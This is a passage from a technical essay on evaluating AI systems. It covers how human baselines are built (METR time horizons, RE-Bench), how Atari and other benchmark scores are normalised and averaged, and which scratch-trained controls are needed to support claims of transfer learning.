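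Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human professionals. It was only about 90 minutes, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so by this measure it had already overtaken the professionals. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, and I think they are right not to treat it as the point at which AI matches professionals. The figure does show that a model with a "two-hour horizon" does not necessarily perform like a person who has two hours.

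METR needed a different rule for RE-Bench because participants had a fixed eight hours to get the highest score they could. It rates all of these tasks at eight hours and counts a model as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Some of those people must have scored below the group's average, so they would have failed by this standard. For HCAST tasks, METR counts only the times of people who succeeded, so an eight-hour rating means something different in the two collections.

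The RE-Bench participants could use AI tools, while METR excluded HCAST runs in which people used prohibited AI tools. Kwa and colleagues note that this help may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. If so, the threshold is higher than unaided experts would have set.

People's familiarity with a project matters even more than these rules. METR gave outside contractors five issues from one of its own code repositories, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held for the whole collection, o3's 110 minutes would correspond to between 6 and 22 minutes of work by someone who already knew the code. Five issues are too few to establish the ratio, but they do show that a horizon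 measures how long tasks take a skilled newcomer.

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. The times for 148 tasks come from people completing them, and researchers estimated the other 21, all in HCAST. They had to estimate when nobody had completed a task under the standard conditions, which is most likely with long tasks. The longest tasks are rated at about 30 hours, but METR paid for only eight.

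This matters more now than in 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On METR's curve, a model with that horizon would succeed on more than half of eight-hour tasks, the length assigned to RE-Bench. To measure horizons much longer than 16 hours, METR would need people to complete tasks that take several working days.

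### What a human baseline should include

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review how 115 human baselines in foundation model evaluations were designed, carried out and reported. Overall, they found that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common.

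A related standard for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), requires a report to give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and how much time they had. The report should also give their results with a measure of uncertainty and describe any important differences between the human test and the AI test. These requirements are useful well outside biology, and the table applies some of them to the baselines in this section.

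| Baseline | People | Score or time used | AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2013 | One beginner | Average of five episodes | None |
| HCAST | Experienced professionals | Geometric mean time of successful runs | Runs with disallowed tools excluded |
| RE-Bench, as METR uses it | Experienced professionals | Average score after 7–9 hours | Allowed |
| TasteVal | 24 specialists, at least two per task | Best attempt on each task | For code only |
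| AppSci-Bench | Two per task | Each attempt separately | Coding assistant allowed |

A headline could call any of these five baselines "human performance", but they represent a novice's average, the speed of successful professionals, the average result of experts who may have used AI, the best result among two or more specialists, and the performance of two people with a coding assistant.

The choice of people for a reference score depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least completed upper secondary education, because it aims to cover the full range of human ability. That sample is sensible for a test of memory or everyday reasoning, but it would be a poor reference for RE-Bench, where most adults could not improve the starting solution. Their average would be close to the floor, so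 the normalised score would be as unstable as the one based on the Seaquest beginner.

More rigorous baselines take a lot of human time. Kwa and colleagues at METR used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours, and still had only a few per task. If 10 of 20 people pass a task, the 95% margin of error on the pass rate is about 22 percentage points either way. With 100 people, it is about 10. But having 100 people spend eight hours each on one task would take 800 hours, nearly a third of METR's total for its whole collection of tasks.

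I don't think every benchmark needs a larger human sample. Larger samples are worth the money when a conclusion depends on a small gap, such as experts' narrow lead over agents after eight hours on RE-Bench. They would have added little to the Seaquest comparison, where one person's score was 270 times the other's and the important fact was who was playing. Describing the participants, their time limit and their tools costs almost nothing, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. Researchers can also save money by testing people on a random subset of the tasks, if they compare the model on the same subset.

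*STREAM* lets evaluators omit a human baseline if they explain why it would be infeasible or uninformative, for example because of cost, legal limits or safety risks. This exception is reasonable for a report that describes only what the model did, but a claim that the model matches experts still requires a comparison with experts.

Even an excellent human sample can't make up for a poor test of the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a rigorous human comparison as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a capability claim. If researchers compare 100 experts with an outdated model, or with a current one that lacks the tools it needs, they will underestimate AI even if they measure the experts accurately.

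## Normalising and averaging scores across tasks

A suite is a collection of tasks that every system attempts under the same rules, and people usually want one score for the whole suite. Averaging the raw scores rarely works because each task has its own units. As Fan points out, Pong scores run from −21 to 21 and Chopper Command scores from 0 to 999,900, so Chopper Command would dominate the average.

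Averaging raw scores distorts the results of Bellemare and colleagues. Two of their Atari agents, Basic and BASS, use the same learning method but encode the screen differently. BASS scored significantly higher in 32 of the 55 games and significantly lower in 18. But Basic's average raw score is about 730 points higher, and 93% of that lead comes from Atlantis, where Basic scored 62,687 and BASS scored 25,375.

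### Three ways to set the scale

Bellemare and colleagues tried three versions of a common scale, which all use the formula for a normalised score but assign 0 and 1 to different raw scores.

The simplest normalisation divides each score by the absolute value of the random agent's average score. In Freeway, random play averages almost zero, so agents that score between 10 and 20 get normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, where random play does well, no learning agent reaches 1. The result also depends on a game's starting score. In Boxing, the best agent tested scored 44.0 and random play scored −1.5, which gives a normalised score of 29. If the game started at 100 instead of 0, the same play would give 144 / 98.5, or 1.5.

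Another version scores the worst of the 37 simple policies as 0 and the best as 1, so any score above 1 beats all of them. This fixes the problem with the starting count, but the gap between the worst and best policies can still be tiny. In Zaxxon, the best simple policy scored 2 points and an agent called LSH scored 3,365, or roughly 1,700 on this scale. LSH appeared far better than the other agents on average only because of Zaxxon.

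The last version scales scores by the range of the algorithms under comparison, so the worst agent in each game gets 0 and the best gets 1. No game can dominate the average, but a score of 1 doesn't mean the agent played well. In Venture, BASS gets 1.0 for 66 points, far below a human's score, because the other four agents scored nothing. In Pong, all five agents lost heavily, averaging between −19.9 and −19.0, but the scale still spreads them from 0 to 1. Scores can also change when another agent is added. BASS gets 1.0 in Seaquest, but adding the planning program that scored 5,132 would reduce this to 0.05.

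Bellemare and colleagues recommend this last scale only alongside other measures. The usual Atari scale instead runs from random play to the professional tester.

### Narrow ranges

Dividing by the gap between floor and reference weights each task, so a raw point counts for more when the gap is smaller. Lu and colleagues list the usual random and human scores for 26 games, and two of them show how far the weights can differ.

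| Game | Random | Human | Value of ten raw points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 83 percentage points |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 0.014 percentage points |

On the normalised scale, one point in Boxing counts about 5,800 times as much as one point in Private Eye. Lu and colleagues studied agents that learn a simulation of a game and practise inside it. They froze the simulation, trained a new policy entirely within it and tested that policy in the real game. For the STORM agent, the new policy scored 86.6 points less than the original in Boxing and 1,100 points less in Private Eye. After normalisation, these losses are 722 and 1.6 percentage points. In an average over all 26 games, Boxing would lower the score by 28 percentage points and Private Eye by 0.06.

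The new policy did worse than the original STORM agent in all 26 games, so the paper's main finding doesn't depend on the weights, though they would matter for a claim about how much worse it was.

A narrow range between the random and human scores also magnifies chance variation. The original STORM agent averaged 36.9 points in Breakout, where random play gets 1.7 and the human 30.5, so its normalised score is 122%. But the standard error over the 20 test episodes is about 54 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish that STORM plays better than the human.

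### Mean and median

Suppose Agent A scores 400 in Breakout but plays at random level in Seaquest and Freeway, while Agent B matches the human score in all three games. Agent A's normalised score in Breakout is (400 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 1,383%.

| | Breakout | Seaquest | Freeway | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1,383% | 0% | 0% | 461% | 0% |
| Agent B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

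A report that gave only the mean could describe Agent A as more than four times as good as a human, even though it has learned only one of the three games. The median, or middle score, is a better guide here, but it doesn't reflect Agent A's achievement in Breakout. Agent B's median would also still be 100% even if B could not play Freeway at all.

On the usual set of 57 games, the median is the 29th score, so an agent could fall to random level in its 28 worst games without changing the median. Fan adds that developers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the few games near the middle. He recommends reporting the mean as well.

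### Capping and the interquartile mean

Capping replaces every score above 100% with 100%, and usually every negative score with 0%. Agent A's capped mean is 33% and Agent B's is 100%. A capped average suits the claim that a system reaches human level across a suite, because extra points in one game can't make up for failure in another. But the average can't distinguish a system that barely matches people from one that far surpasses them. According to Fan, Agent57 leads on capped scores, but MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, has a higher ordinary mean and a higher median.

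The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the results than the median but still limits the effect of extreme scores. The table shows all four averages for an invented system with normalised scores of 0, 0, 40, 60, 80, 140, 500 and 3,000% on eight tasks.

| | Mean | Median | Capped mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
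| Original scores | 478% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| The 3,000% falls to 500% | 165% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Both zeros rise to 40% | 488% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Only the mean changes in response to the large fall on the system's best task. The median and the interquartile mean also do not change when two complete failures are fixed, which could be the most important improvement for anyone who needs a reliable system. Only the capped mean rises substantially after that fix.

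A score distribution avoids the need to choose one average. It shows, for each normalised score, the share of tasks on which a system did at least that well. The invented system reaches 50% on five of the eight tasks and 100% on three. Bellemare and colleagues plotted such curves for their agents. If one agent's curve is above another's everywhere, the first agent is generally better. The curves for Agents A and B cross, with B ahead at every level above zero up to 100% and A ahead from there to 1,383%, so the choice between them depends on what the user needs. A distribution doesn't show which tasks a system failed, and two systems with identical curves may have succeeded on different tasks.

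### A 2026 comparison

In *ANO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five methods for training reinforcement-learning agents, including their own, ANO. They tested each method with three settings and ran each of the 15 resulting versions five times on each of 40 Atari games. They normalised the scores using random play as the floor and a human score as the reference, then averaged them with rliable, the software that accompanies *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021).

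| Version | Interquartile mean | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANO, boundary 0.2 | 0.94 | 3.86 | 0.81 |
| PAPO, best setting | 0.93 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| ANO, boundary 0.3 | 0.83 | 5.53 | 0.61 |

The boundary setting limits how far each update can move the policy. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 gives ANO the highest mean of all 15 versions, but only the ninth-highest interquartile mean and the twelfth-highest median. Someone who compared only the means would pick a version that does worse than most in a typical game. All three versions have a mean of at least 386% of the human score and a median below 100%, so a few games with very high scores account for the apparently superhuman average.

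ANO narrowly leads PAPO on the interquartile mean, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.11, so the lead is not evidence that ANO is better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on six simulated robots. No human can supply a reference score for controlling a robot's joints directly, so they used the scores of an older algorithm, TD3, instead. A normalised score of 1 therefore means TD3 level on the robot tasks but human level in the other half of the paper.

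Even the random-agent score used as the floor can depend on which published results a researcher copies. For Elevator Action, one paper used a random score of 0 and a human score of 3,000, both taken from an earlier paper. The random agent of Bellemare and colleagues averaged 1,041 points in that game, which would be 35% of human level on this scale. The test conditions differed, so both random scores could be correct.

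### How a new reference reverses a ranking

Changing the reference score, as long as it stays above the floor, never changes the order of systems on a single task, but it can change the order of their averages. Bellemare and colleagues report scores for random play, a beginner and their agents. For two of those agents, with random play as the floor, the order of the averages depends on whether the reference is the beginner or the professional tester.

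| Agent | Asterix | Seaquest | Mean, beginner = 100% | Mean, tester = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASS | 860 | 665 | 665% | 4.1% |
| LSH | 987 | 509 | 522% | 4.7% |

BASS wins against the beginner and LSH wins against the tester, although neither agent's play has changed. The difference between two agents' means over n tasks explains why:

difference in means = (1/n) × the sum over tasks of (first agent's score − second agent's score) / (reference − floor)

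LSH leads by about 127 points in Asterix and trails by about 156 in Seaquest. The beginner barely beat random play in Seaquest, so when scores are normalised against the beginner, a Seaquest point counts about seven times as much as an Asterix point. The tester was far better at Seaquest, so when scores are normalised against the tester, an Asterix point counts about five times as much as a Seaquest point.

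If every reference score is above its task's floor, changing the references can reverse which of two agents has the higher mean only when each agent leads on at least one task. Rankings by median can also reverse. Fan reports that MuZero has a much higher median than the agent he helped to develop when scores are normalised to the tester's, but a lower one when they are normalised to world records.

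A geometric mean, which multiplies the normalised scores and takes the root, would remove this problem because the references cancel out when two agents are compared. BASS comes out about 7% ahead of LSH whichever human is the reference. But a single score at the floor makes the whole result zero, so Agent A would get 0 despite scoring 1,383% in Breakout. Negative scores can make the result meaningless.

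### When the reference is below the floor

If the reference is worse than the floor, as the beginner was in Boxing, higher raw scores become lower normalised scores. A stricter floor can cause the same problem. In Asterix, repeating one action earns 650 points and the beginner earned 620, so using 650 as the floor turns LSH's 987 points into −1,123%. Capping would turn this into 0% and hide the error.

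Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran into the problem in *Absolute Policy Optimization* when they compared agents on 62 Atari games. They used random play as the floor and TRPO, an established training method, as the reference, but TRPO can score below random play. They inverted the fraction when both the agent and TRPO scored below the floor. The table shows the effect in an invented game where random play scores 100 and TRPO scores 80.

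| Agent's raw score | Ordinary formula | With their correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200% | 50% |
| 90 | 50% | 200% |
| 99 | 5% | 2,000% |
| 101 | −5% | −5% |
| 120 | −100% | −100% |

The correction puts the first three agents in the right order, but it works only when every agent is below the floor. An agent that improves from 99 to 101 drops from 2,000% to −5%, so the best agent gets the lowest score. Zhao and colleagues also counted how often each method had the highest final score, which doesn't depend on the normalisation. Their own method won 29 of the 62 games, and PPO, the runner-up, won 17.

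A better remedy is to use a reference score clearly above the floor. With the tester's 8,503 points in Asterix as the reference, LSH gets 4.3% even against the stricter floor. If no such reference exists, the evaluator can report that task's raw score separately and state that the average excludes it.

### Suites for language models

The references in OWE-Bench range from exact maximums to targets that authors chose, so an average of 50% does not mean that a system is halfway to any single standard. A plain average of AutoLab and RE-Bench scores would treat equal achievements differently, because matching the reference solution earns 0.5 on AutoLab and 1 on RE-Bench.

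Averaging raw percentages correct also uses a scale, with 0% as the floor and 100% as the reference for every test. If an index combines a yes-or-no test, where guessing earns 50%, with a test of open questions, where guessing earns nothing, both tests still have a floor of 0%.

| Model | Yes-or-no test | Open questions | Raw mean | Mean with chance as the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 40% | 65% | 60% |
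| Q | 70% | 62% | 66% | 51% |

Model Q leads by one point on the raw mean but trails by nine when scores are rescaled with chance as the floor. The raw mean gives a percentage point the same weight on both tests, although the yes-or-no test has only half as much room above guessing as the other. Readers can check for such reversals if the publisher lists each test's raw score, floor and reference. When two defensible scales rank the systems differently, the average doesn't show which is better, and the systems have to be compared test by test.

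## The controls a transfer claim needs

A transfer claim compares a system's performance on a new task (the target task) with what the same system would have achieved, given the same data and effort on that task, without its earlier training. No one can test the same system both with and without that training, so the scratch control, a copy trained from random weights, stands in for the counterfactual.

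Beating a random policy does not establish transfer. Suppose random play earns 5 points in a game and a pre-trained agent earns 70 after a week of practice. The 65-point lead shows that the agent can play, but the practice may account for all of it. A control agent trained from scratch with the same practice might also earn 70. If it earned 80, the earlier training would have done harm, which researchers call negative transfer.

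A random policy is closer to the right control if the agent has not practiced the target task, because an untrained network also plays without skill. Even then, Taylor and Stone (2009) point out in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* that the agent's lead over a random policy describes only performance before learning begins.

### One pair of learning curves, several answers

Taylor and Stone describe five measures for comparing an agent's learning curve with that of an agent without earlier training. The head start, which they call the jumpstart, is the difference in score before any practice on the target task. Final performance is the difference once both agents have stopped improving, and time to threshold is the practice each needs to reach a chosen score. Total reward is the area under a learning curve. The transfer ratio compares the two areas:

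transfer ratio = (area with transfer − area without transfer) / area without transfer

In a hypothetical game, the control trained from scratch starts at 0, gains 2 points per hour and levels off at 80. The pre-trained agent starts at 40, improves at the same rate and also levels off at 80.

| Measure | Scratch control | Pre-trained agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | 0 points | 40 points | 40 points |
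| Time to reach 45 points | 22.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 9 times as fast |
| Time to reach 80 points | 40 hours | 20 hours | Twice as fast |
| Final performance | 80 points | 80 points | None |
| Area after 40 hours | 1,600 | 2,800 | Ratio of 0.75 |
| Area after 100 hours | 6,400 | 7,600 | Ratio of 0.19 |

The pre-trained agent is 20 hours ahead until the control catches up. This head start is very useful to someone who can train for only ten hours, but not to someone who only wants the best final agent. The transfer ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.19 just because the test runs longer. The ratio also depends on the game's starting score. If both agents began with an extra 100 points, the ratio after 40 hours would be 0.21.

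Real results can diverge in the same way. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute pre-trained robot policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on individual tasks. The controls were trained from scratch on the same tasks. On five difficult simulated tasks that were absent from the pre-training data, the pre-trained policies needed less than 30% of the task-specific data to match the controls. On 16 simpler tasks that were in the pre-training data, they had a statistically significant lead in success rate on only three under normal test conditions, but on ten when the researchers altered those conditions.

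### Transfer measured in data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) expressed the gain from pre-training as an amount of data. They trained language models to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pre-training on ordinary text, and compared their loss, a measure of prediction error. They defined "effective data transferred" as the extra Python that a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to match the pre-trained model's loss.

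For a model with 40 million parameters (adjustable weights), fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the effective data transferred was about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, or 300 million characters. Across many models, the results roughly followed

effective data transferred = k × D^α × N^β

where D is the number of fine-tuning characters and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Ten times as much fine-tuning data therefore increases the transferred data only 1.5 times, so pre-training matters less and less relative to the real data. In the example above, the formula gives about 140 million characters instead of 300 million, so it is best used for orders of magnitude.

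The formula applies only when target data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most 10% of what a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. With plentiful data, their smallest models did better when trained from scratch than after pre-training. They called this ossification, on the theory that pre-training can leave weights in a state that is hard to change with later training. But they had done little tuning of the pre-trained models and acknowledged that more tuning might have fixed the problem.

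A large multiple of data can also correspond to a tiny improvement in loss. Once the scratch model's learning curve is nearly flat, the model needs much more data to improve even slightly, so a small error in measuring the loss produces a large error in the data estimate.

### Blind guess, scratch and maximal supervision

Losses on different tasks have different units. To put them on one scale, Atanov, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning*, combined three controls:

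- The blind guess is the single constant answer with the lowest loss. If the loss is the error rate, this is the majority-class baseline.
- The scratch control gets the same target data as the pre-trained model.
- Maximal supervision also starts from random weights but uses far more target data, to estimate the best achievable result. For judging depth in photographs, this control had 1.2 million images, while the transfer tests used between 100 and 100,000.

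The blind guess and maximal supervision set the ends of the scale:

calibrated risk = (loss − maximal-supervision loss) / (blind-guess loss − maximal-supervision loss)

This is 1 minus a normalised score with the blind guess as the floor and maximal supervision as the reference, so lower is better. The scratch control then shows how much of the result is due to pre-training:

relative improvement = (scratch control's calibrated risk − pre-trained model's calibrated risk) / scratch control's calibrated risk

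An invented example shows how much depends on the scratch control.

| Model | Loss | Calibrated risk | Pre-trained model's relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 1.0 | 1 | |
| Maximal supervision | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Pre-trained | 0.4 | 0.25 | |
| Scratch, untuned | 0.8 | 0.75 | 67% |
| Scratch, tuned | 0.45 | 0.31 | 20% |

The pre-trained model is the same in both comparisons. Most of the 67% came from poor settings in the control trained from scratch, such as an untuned learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

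The blind-guess loss cancels out of the relative improvement. For the untuned control, the relative improvement is (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.2). If the scratch control had a loss of 1.3 and the pre-trained model 1.0, the relative improvement would be 27%, although the pre-trained model would be no better than a constant answer. A report should therefore give the calibrated risks too. The relative improvement also depends on the estimate of the best achievable loss. If that estimate were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the 20% improvement over the tuned control would become 33%.

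### What the controls showed for vision models

The relative improvement usually changes with the amount of target data, so Atanov and colleagues also calculated a cumulative improvement over a range of dataset sizes. If s is the scratch control's calibrated risk and p is the pre-trained model's at the same dataset size, then

cumulative improvement = ∫ (s − p) ds / ∫ s ds

A method scores 0.5 if it always halves the scratch control's calibrated risk and 0 if it never reduces that risk. Integrating over s instead of the number of images keeps the largest datasets, where the curves are nearly flat, from dominating the result.

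*Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning* applies its control baselines to self-supervised vision models, which learn from images without human labels. SwAV trains a model to give similar descriptions to altered versions of the same picture, the jigsaw method to put shuffled pieces back in place, and the colourisation method to add colour to grey images. Two of the target tasks are to predict each pixel's distance from the camera (depth) and the direction its surface faces (surface normals). The others are to classify everyday photographs (ImageNet), satellite images (EuroSAT) and small photographs (CIFAR-100). The paper's supplement lists the cumulative improvements.

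| Pre-training | Surface normals | Depth | ImageNet | EuroSAT | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 0.297 | 0.379 | 0.606 | 0.624 | 1.027 |
| Jigsaw | 0.257 | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.473 | 0.546 |
| Colourisation | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.058 | 0.308 | 0.112 |

SwAV helped more with classification than with pixel-wise tasks, and its lead over the jigsaw method was much larger on ImageNet than on depth estimation. Atanov and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed their methods with classification in mind.

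Some of the gap comes instead from the training images. All three models in the table were trained on ImageNet pictures, while the pixel-wise tasks use photographs of building interiors. When SwAV was trained on interiors, its cumulative improvement rose to 0.473 for surface normals and 0.431 for depth, both still below its 0.606 on ImageNet. The EuroSAT result also supports the original explanation, because SwAV gained 0.624 there even though satellite images look very different from ImageNet photographs.

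SwAV's value for CIFAR-100 is above 1 because maximal supervision underestimated the best achievable result. The whole training set has only 50,000 images, so some pre-trained models beat maximal supervision. Comparisons between tasks also assume that equal changes in calibrated risk represent equal changes in quality, which may be false, so comparing two methods on the same task is safer.

### Making the comparison fair

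The scratch control represents the counterfactual only if the two sides, or arms, of the experiment differ in nothing but the earlier training. Five things should be equal:

- the architecture, meaning the design of the network
- the target data, including the examples used for validation and testing
- the tuning budget, meaning the effort spent on finding good settings
- the computation available for training on the target task
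- the rule for deciding when to stop training

In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained models that interpret electrical recordings of the brain with controls that had the same architectures but were trained from random weights. Eight of the ten pre-trained models were ahead of their controls after the first pass through the target data, and all ten were ahead by the last pass. A simpler network trained from scratch is a useful extra comparison. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found one surprisingly competitive with pre-trained vision models for controlling robots. This second comparison tests whether pre-training is worth using at all, but it can't isolate the effect of pre-training because the difference in architecture could explain the result.

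Even when both arms get the same amount of target data, the tester has to choose that amount. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the mean gain rose from 0.4% to 8.2% as the labelled data went from 2% to 100% of the training set. Atanov and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the advantage shrinking as labels became plentiful. These findings may be compatible, since Chen and colleagues measured differences in accuracy-type scores, which could be small at 2% because neither arm had enough labels to do well. A test at one dataset size would have missed the trend in either study.

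Tuning both arms of a comparison equally can require different settings, because the best setting depends on where training starts. On CIFAR-100, Atanov and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for models trained from scratch than for pre-trained ones. Researchers can neglect the tuning of either arm. *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* reports that ordinary fine-tuning did far better than earlier comparisons of transfer methods had suggested.

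The limits on computation and the stopping rule can conflict. On small datasets, Hernandez and colleagues' pre-trained models needed two to five times fewer passes through the data than models trained from scratch. A fixed number of passes that suited the pre-trained arm would therefore have stopped the scratch arm too early. Letting each arm train until its validation score stops improving avoids this, but gives the scratch arm more computation. Fixing the computation is right for testing whether pre-training helps at a given amount of computation. If the claim is that pre-training leads to a better final model, both arms should train to convergence.

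Both arms also need several runs, and the scratch arm may need more. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) compared pre-trained and scratch-trained networks that approximate physical simulations. Across three runs on one target, the pre-trained model's error on one measure ranged from 0.0360 to 0.0394. The scratch control's range was 4.1 times as wide on that target and 2.1 times as wide on another. The pre-trained runs all began from the same weights, while each scratch run began from new ones, so one unlucky scratch run could make pre-training look better than it is. The pre-trained models' lead was much larger than the variation among their own runs, so the paper's main result did not depend on one lucky run.

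A transfer claim needs repeated training as well as repeated testing. The Toyota researchers usually ran each policy 200 times per simulated task, and in the real-world trials they randomised the order and did not tell the evaluators which policy was running. These precautions make the comparison between those particular policies reliable, but the researchers' uncertainty estimates leave out the variation from retraining each policy.

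### Charging for the earlier training

If pre-training took 30 hours in the invented game, the pre-trained agent would need 50 hours in total to reach 80 points, compared with 40 for the scratch control. Taylor and Stone call counting the pre-training hours a total time scenario. Their target task time scenario leaves out the 30 hours because they have already been spent. They note that most methods in their survey did not count the earlier training time, even though most also relied on a person to choose the earlier tasks.

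Pretraining computation can arguably be ignored because the model often exists already. Hernandez and colleagues make this argument about models such as GPT-3, since someone who downloads or rents one doesn't have to train it again. But a developer who has to build the model could have used the same computation on the target task, which is a reason to count it.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that this choice can reverse a conclusion. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model instead of directly from text. They calculated the best use of a fixed amount of computation under four rules, which counted the computation for training the teacher, for running it, for both or for neither. When the total included training the teacher, learning directly from text always produced the better model. When the teacher already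 existed, distillation produced the better model up to a certain amount of computation, which was higher for larger students.

The two positions can be reconciled by considering how many tasks reuse the same pre-trained model. Suppose pre-training takes 1,000 hours of computation, fine-tuning takes 10 hours per task and training from scratch takes 40. Pre-training for a single task would use far more computation than it saves, but it saves 30 hours on each task, so it reduces total computation from the 34th task onward. Researchers can report pre-training computation separately and let readers divide it by the number of tasks they have in mind.

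### When nobody can retrain the model

Outside researchers can't retrain a frontier model, and its developer would rarely pay to do so for one comparison. A strict scratch control would often be pointless anyway, because a network trained only on a few hundred laboratory questions could not read English, and almost all of the frontier model's score would count as transfer. People usually want to know which part of the earlier training helped, and they can test this by removing or reducing one part.

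*EgoScale* (2026) removed whole training stages to compare four versions of a policy for robot hands: one trained from scratch, one pre-trained on a large collection of human demonstrations, one given only a smaller set of matched human and robot data, and one given both. The large collection alone improved average task completion by more than 55% over training from scratch, and on most tasks it also beat the matched data alone. The version given both did best. The two versions given only one of the datasets were needed to tell which data produced the improvement.

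For a frontier model, the equivalent control is a copy saved before the training stage being tested. If that stage involved a lot of extra computation, the control should get the same amount of training on unrelated material.

Another substitute is to vary the quantity of pre-training. Chen and colleagues held one architecture fixed and increased its pre-training data from 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings. Average performance rose by 6.69 percentage points when the training and test data came from the same people, and by 4.22 when they came from different people. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a curve to such results for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters:

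loss = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E

Here p is the number of pre-training tokens (pieces of text), f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the lowest possible loss, and the other letters are constants. More pre-training shrinks the term with p but leaves G, the transfer gap, unchanged. If G is large, more pre-training of the same kind would soon stop helping. According to the paper, a different formula might fit better.

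A partly trained control has already gained something from pre-training, so the difference between it and the full model normally understates the total transfer. That difference supports the claim that more pre-training helped, but it doesn't show how the model would have done without any pre-training.

Researchers can also run the full experiment on small models and extrapolate. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that, for a model the size of GPT-3, pre-training on text was equivalent to training on about 370 million characters of Python. They described the calculation as relatively speculative, since it went beyond their data by a factor of 100 in model size and 100,000 in fine-tuning data.

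That estimate would also be misleading if the pre-training text had contained enough Python to explain the result. Hernandez and colleagues' larger models performed as if they had seen Python amounting to 0.3% of the text, so the researchers tested this possibility by adding another 0.3%. If the models had only been using Python already in the text, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It increased 4.5 times, so most of the original effect was real transfer. To avoid the same risk, Chen and colleagues excluded results where a model's pre-training data overlapped with the test dataset.

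Small open models also let researchers train many controls. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied whether student models pick up a teacher model's preference for a particular animal. It counted transfer only when a student was more likely to name the animal than every matched control was. This protects against counting a chance result as transfer, much as the maximum random baseline does when a model is tested with multiple prompts. But where the paper reports the size of the effect only among students that passed this test, the figures overstate the average gain across all students.

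## Transfer claims retested against stronger baselines

Several well-known transfer claims shrank or reversed when other researchers repeated the comparison with a better baseline. The original studies had at least one of four faults:

- they tuned the control too little
- they stopped training the control too early
- they left out a simpler method that would have done about as well
- they never removed the pre-trained part to check that it mattered

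### Frozen language models on images and arithmetic

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a language model learns ways of processing information that also work on other kinds of data. The researchers took GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and froze its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, and its feedforward layers, which process each position separately. They trained only the input and output layers and a few small sets of parameters for position and scaling, which together made up about 0.09% of the network on one image task. Any information passing between parts of an image therefore went through weights learned from text.

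The controls were transformers, the same type of network as GPT-2, trained from scratch with all their weights updated. Lu and colleagues reported comparable performance on seven tasks. The table gives accuracy on four of them. In ListOps, the model computes the result of nested operations on lists of digits. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. The fourth task presents the CIFAR-10 images in grey, one pixel at a time.

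| Task | Frozen, pre-trained | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.4% | 38% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10 by pixel | 38.6% | 42% |

The frozen model's lead on CIFAR-10 depends on its size. The frozen model had 36 layers, while the control had three because larger networks were hard to train from scratch. A frozen model with 12 layers scored 68.2%, below the control. For ListOps and the pixel task, Lu and colleagues took the control's score from another paper, which had tuned its models extensively. They had hardly tuned their own models, so they could argue that these comparisons favoured the control.

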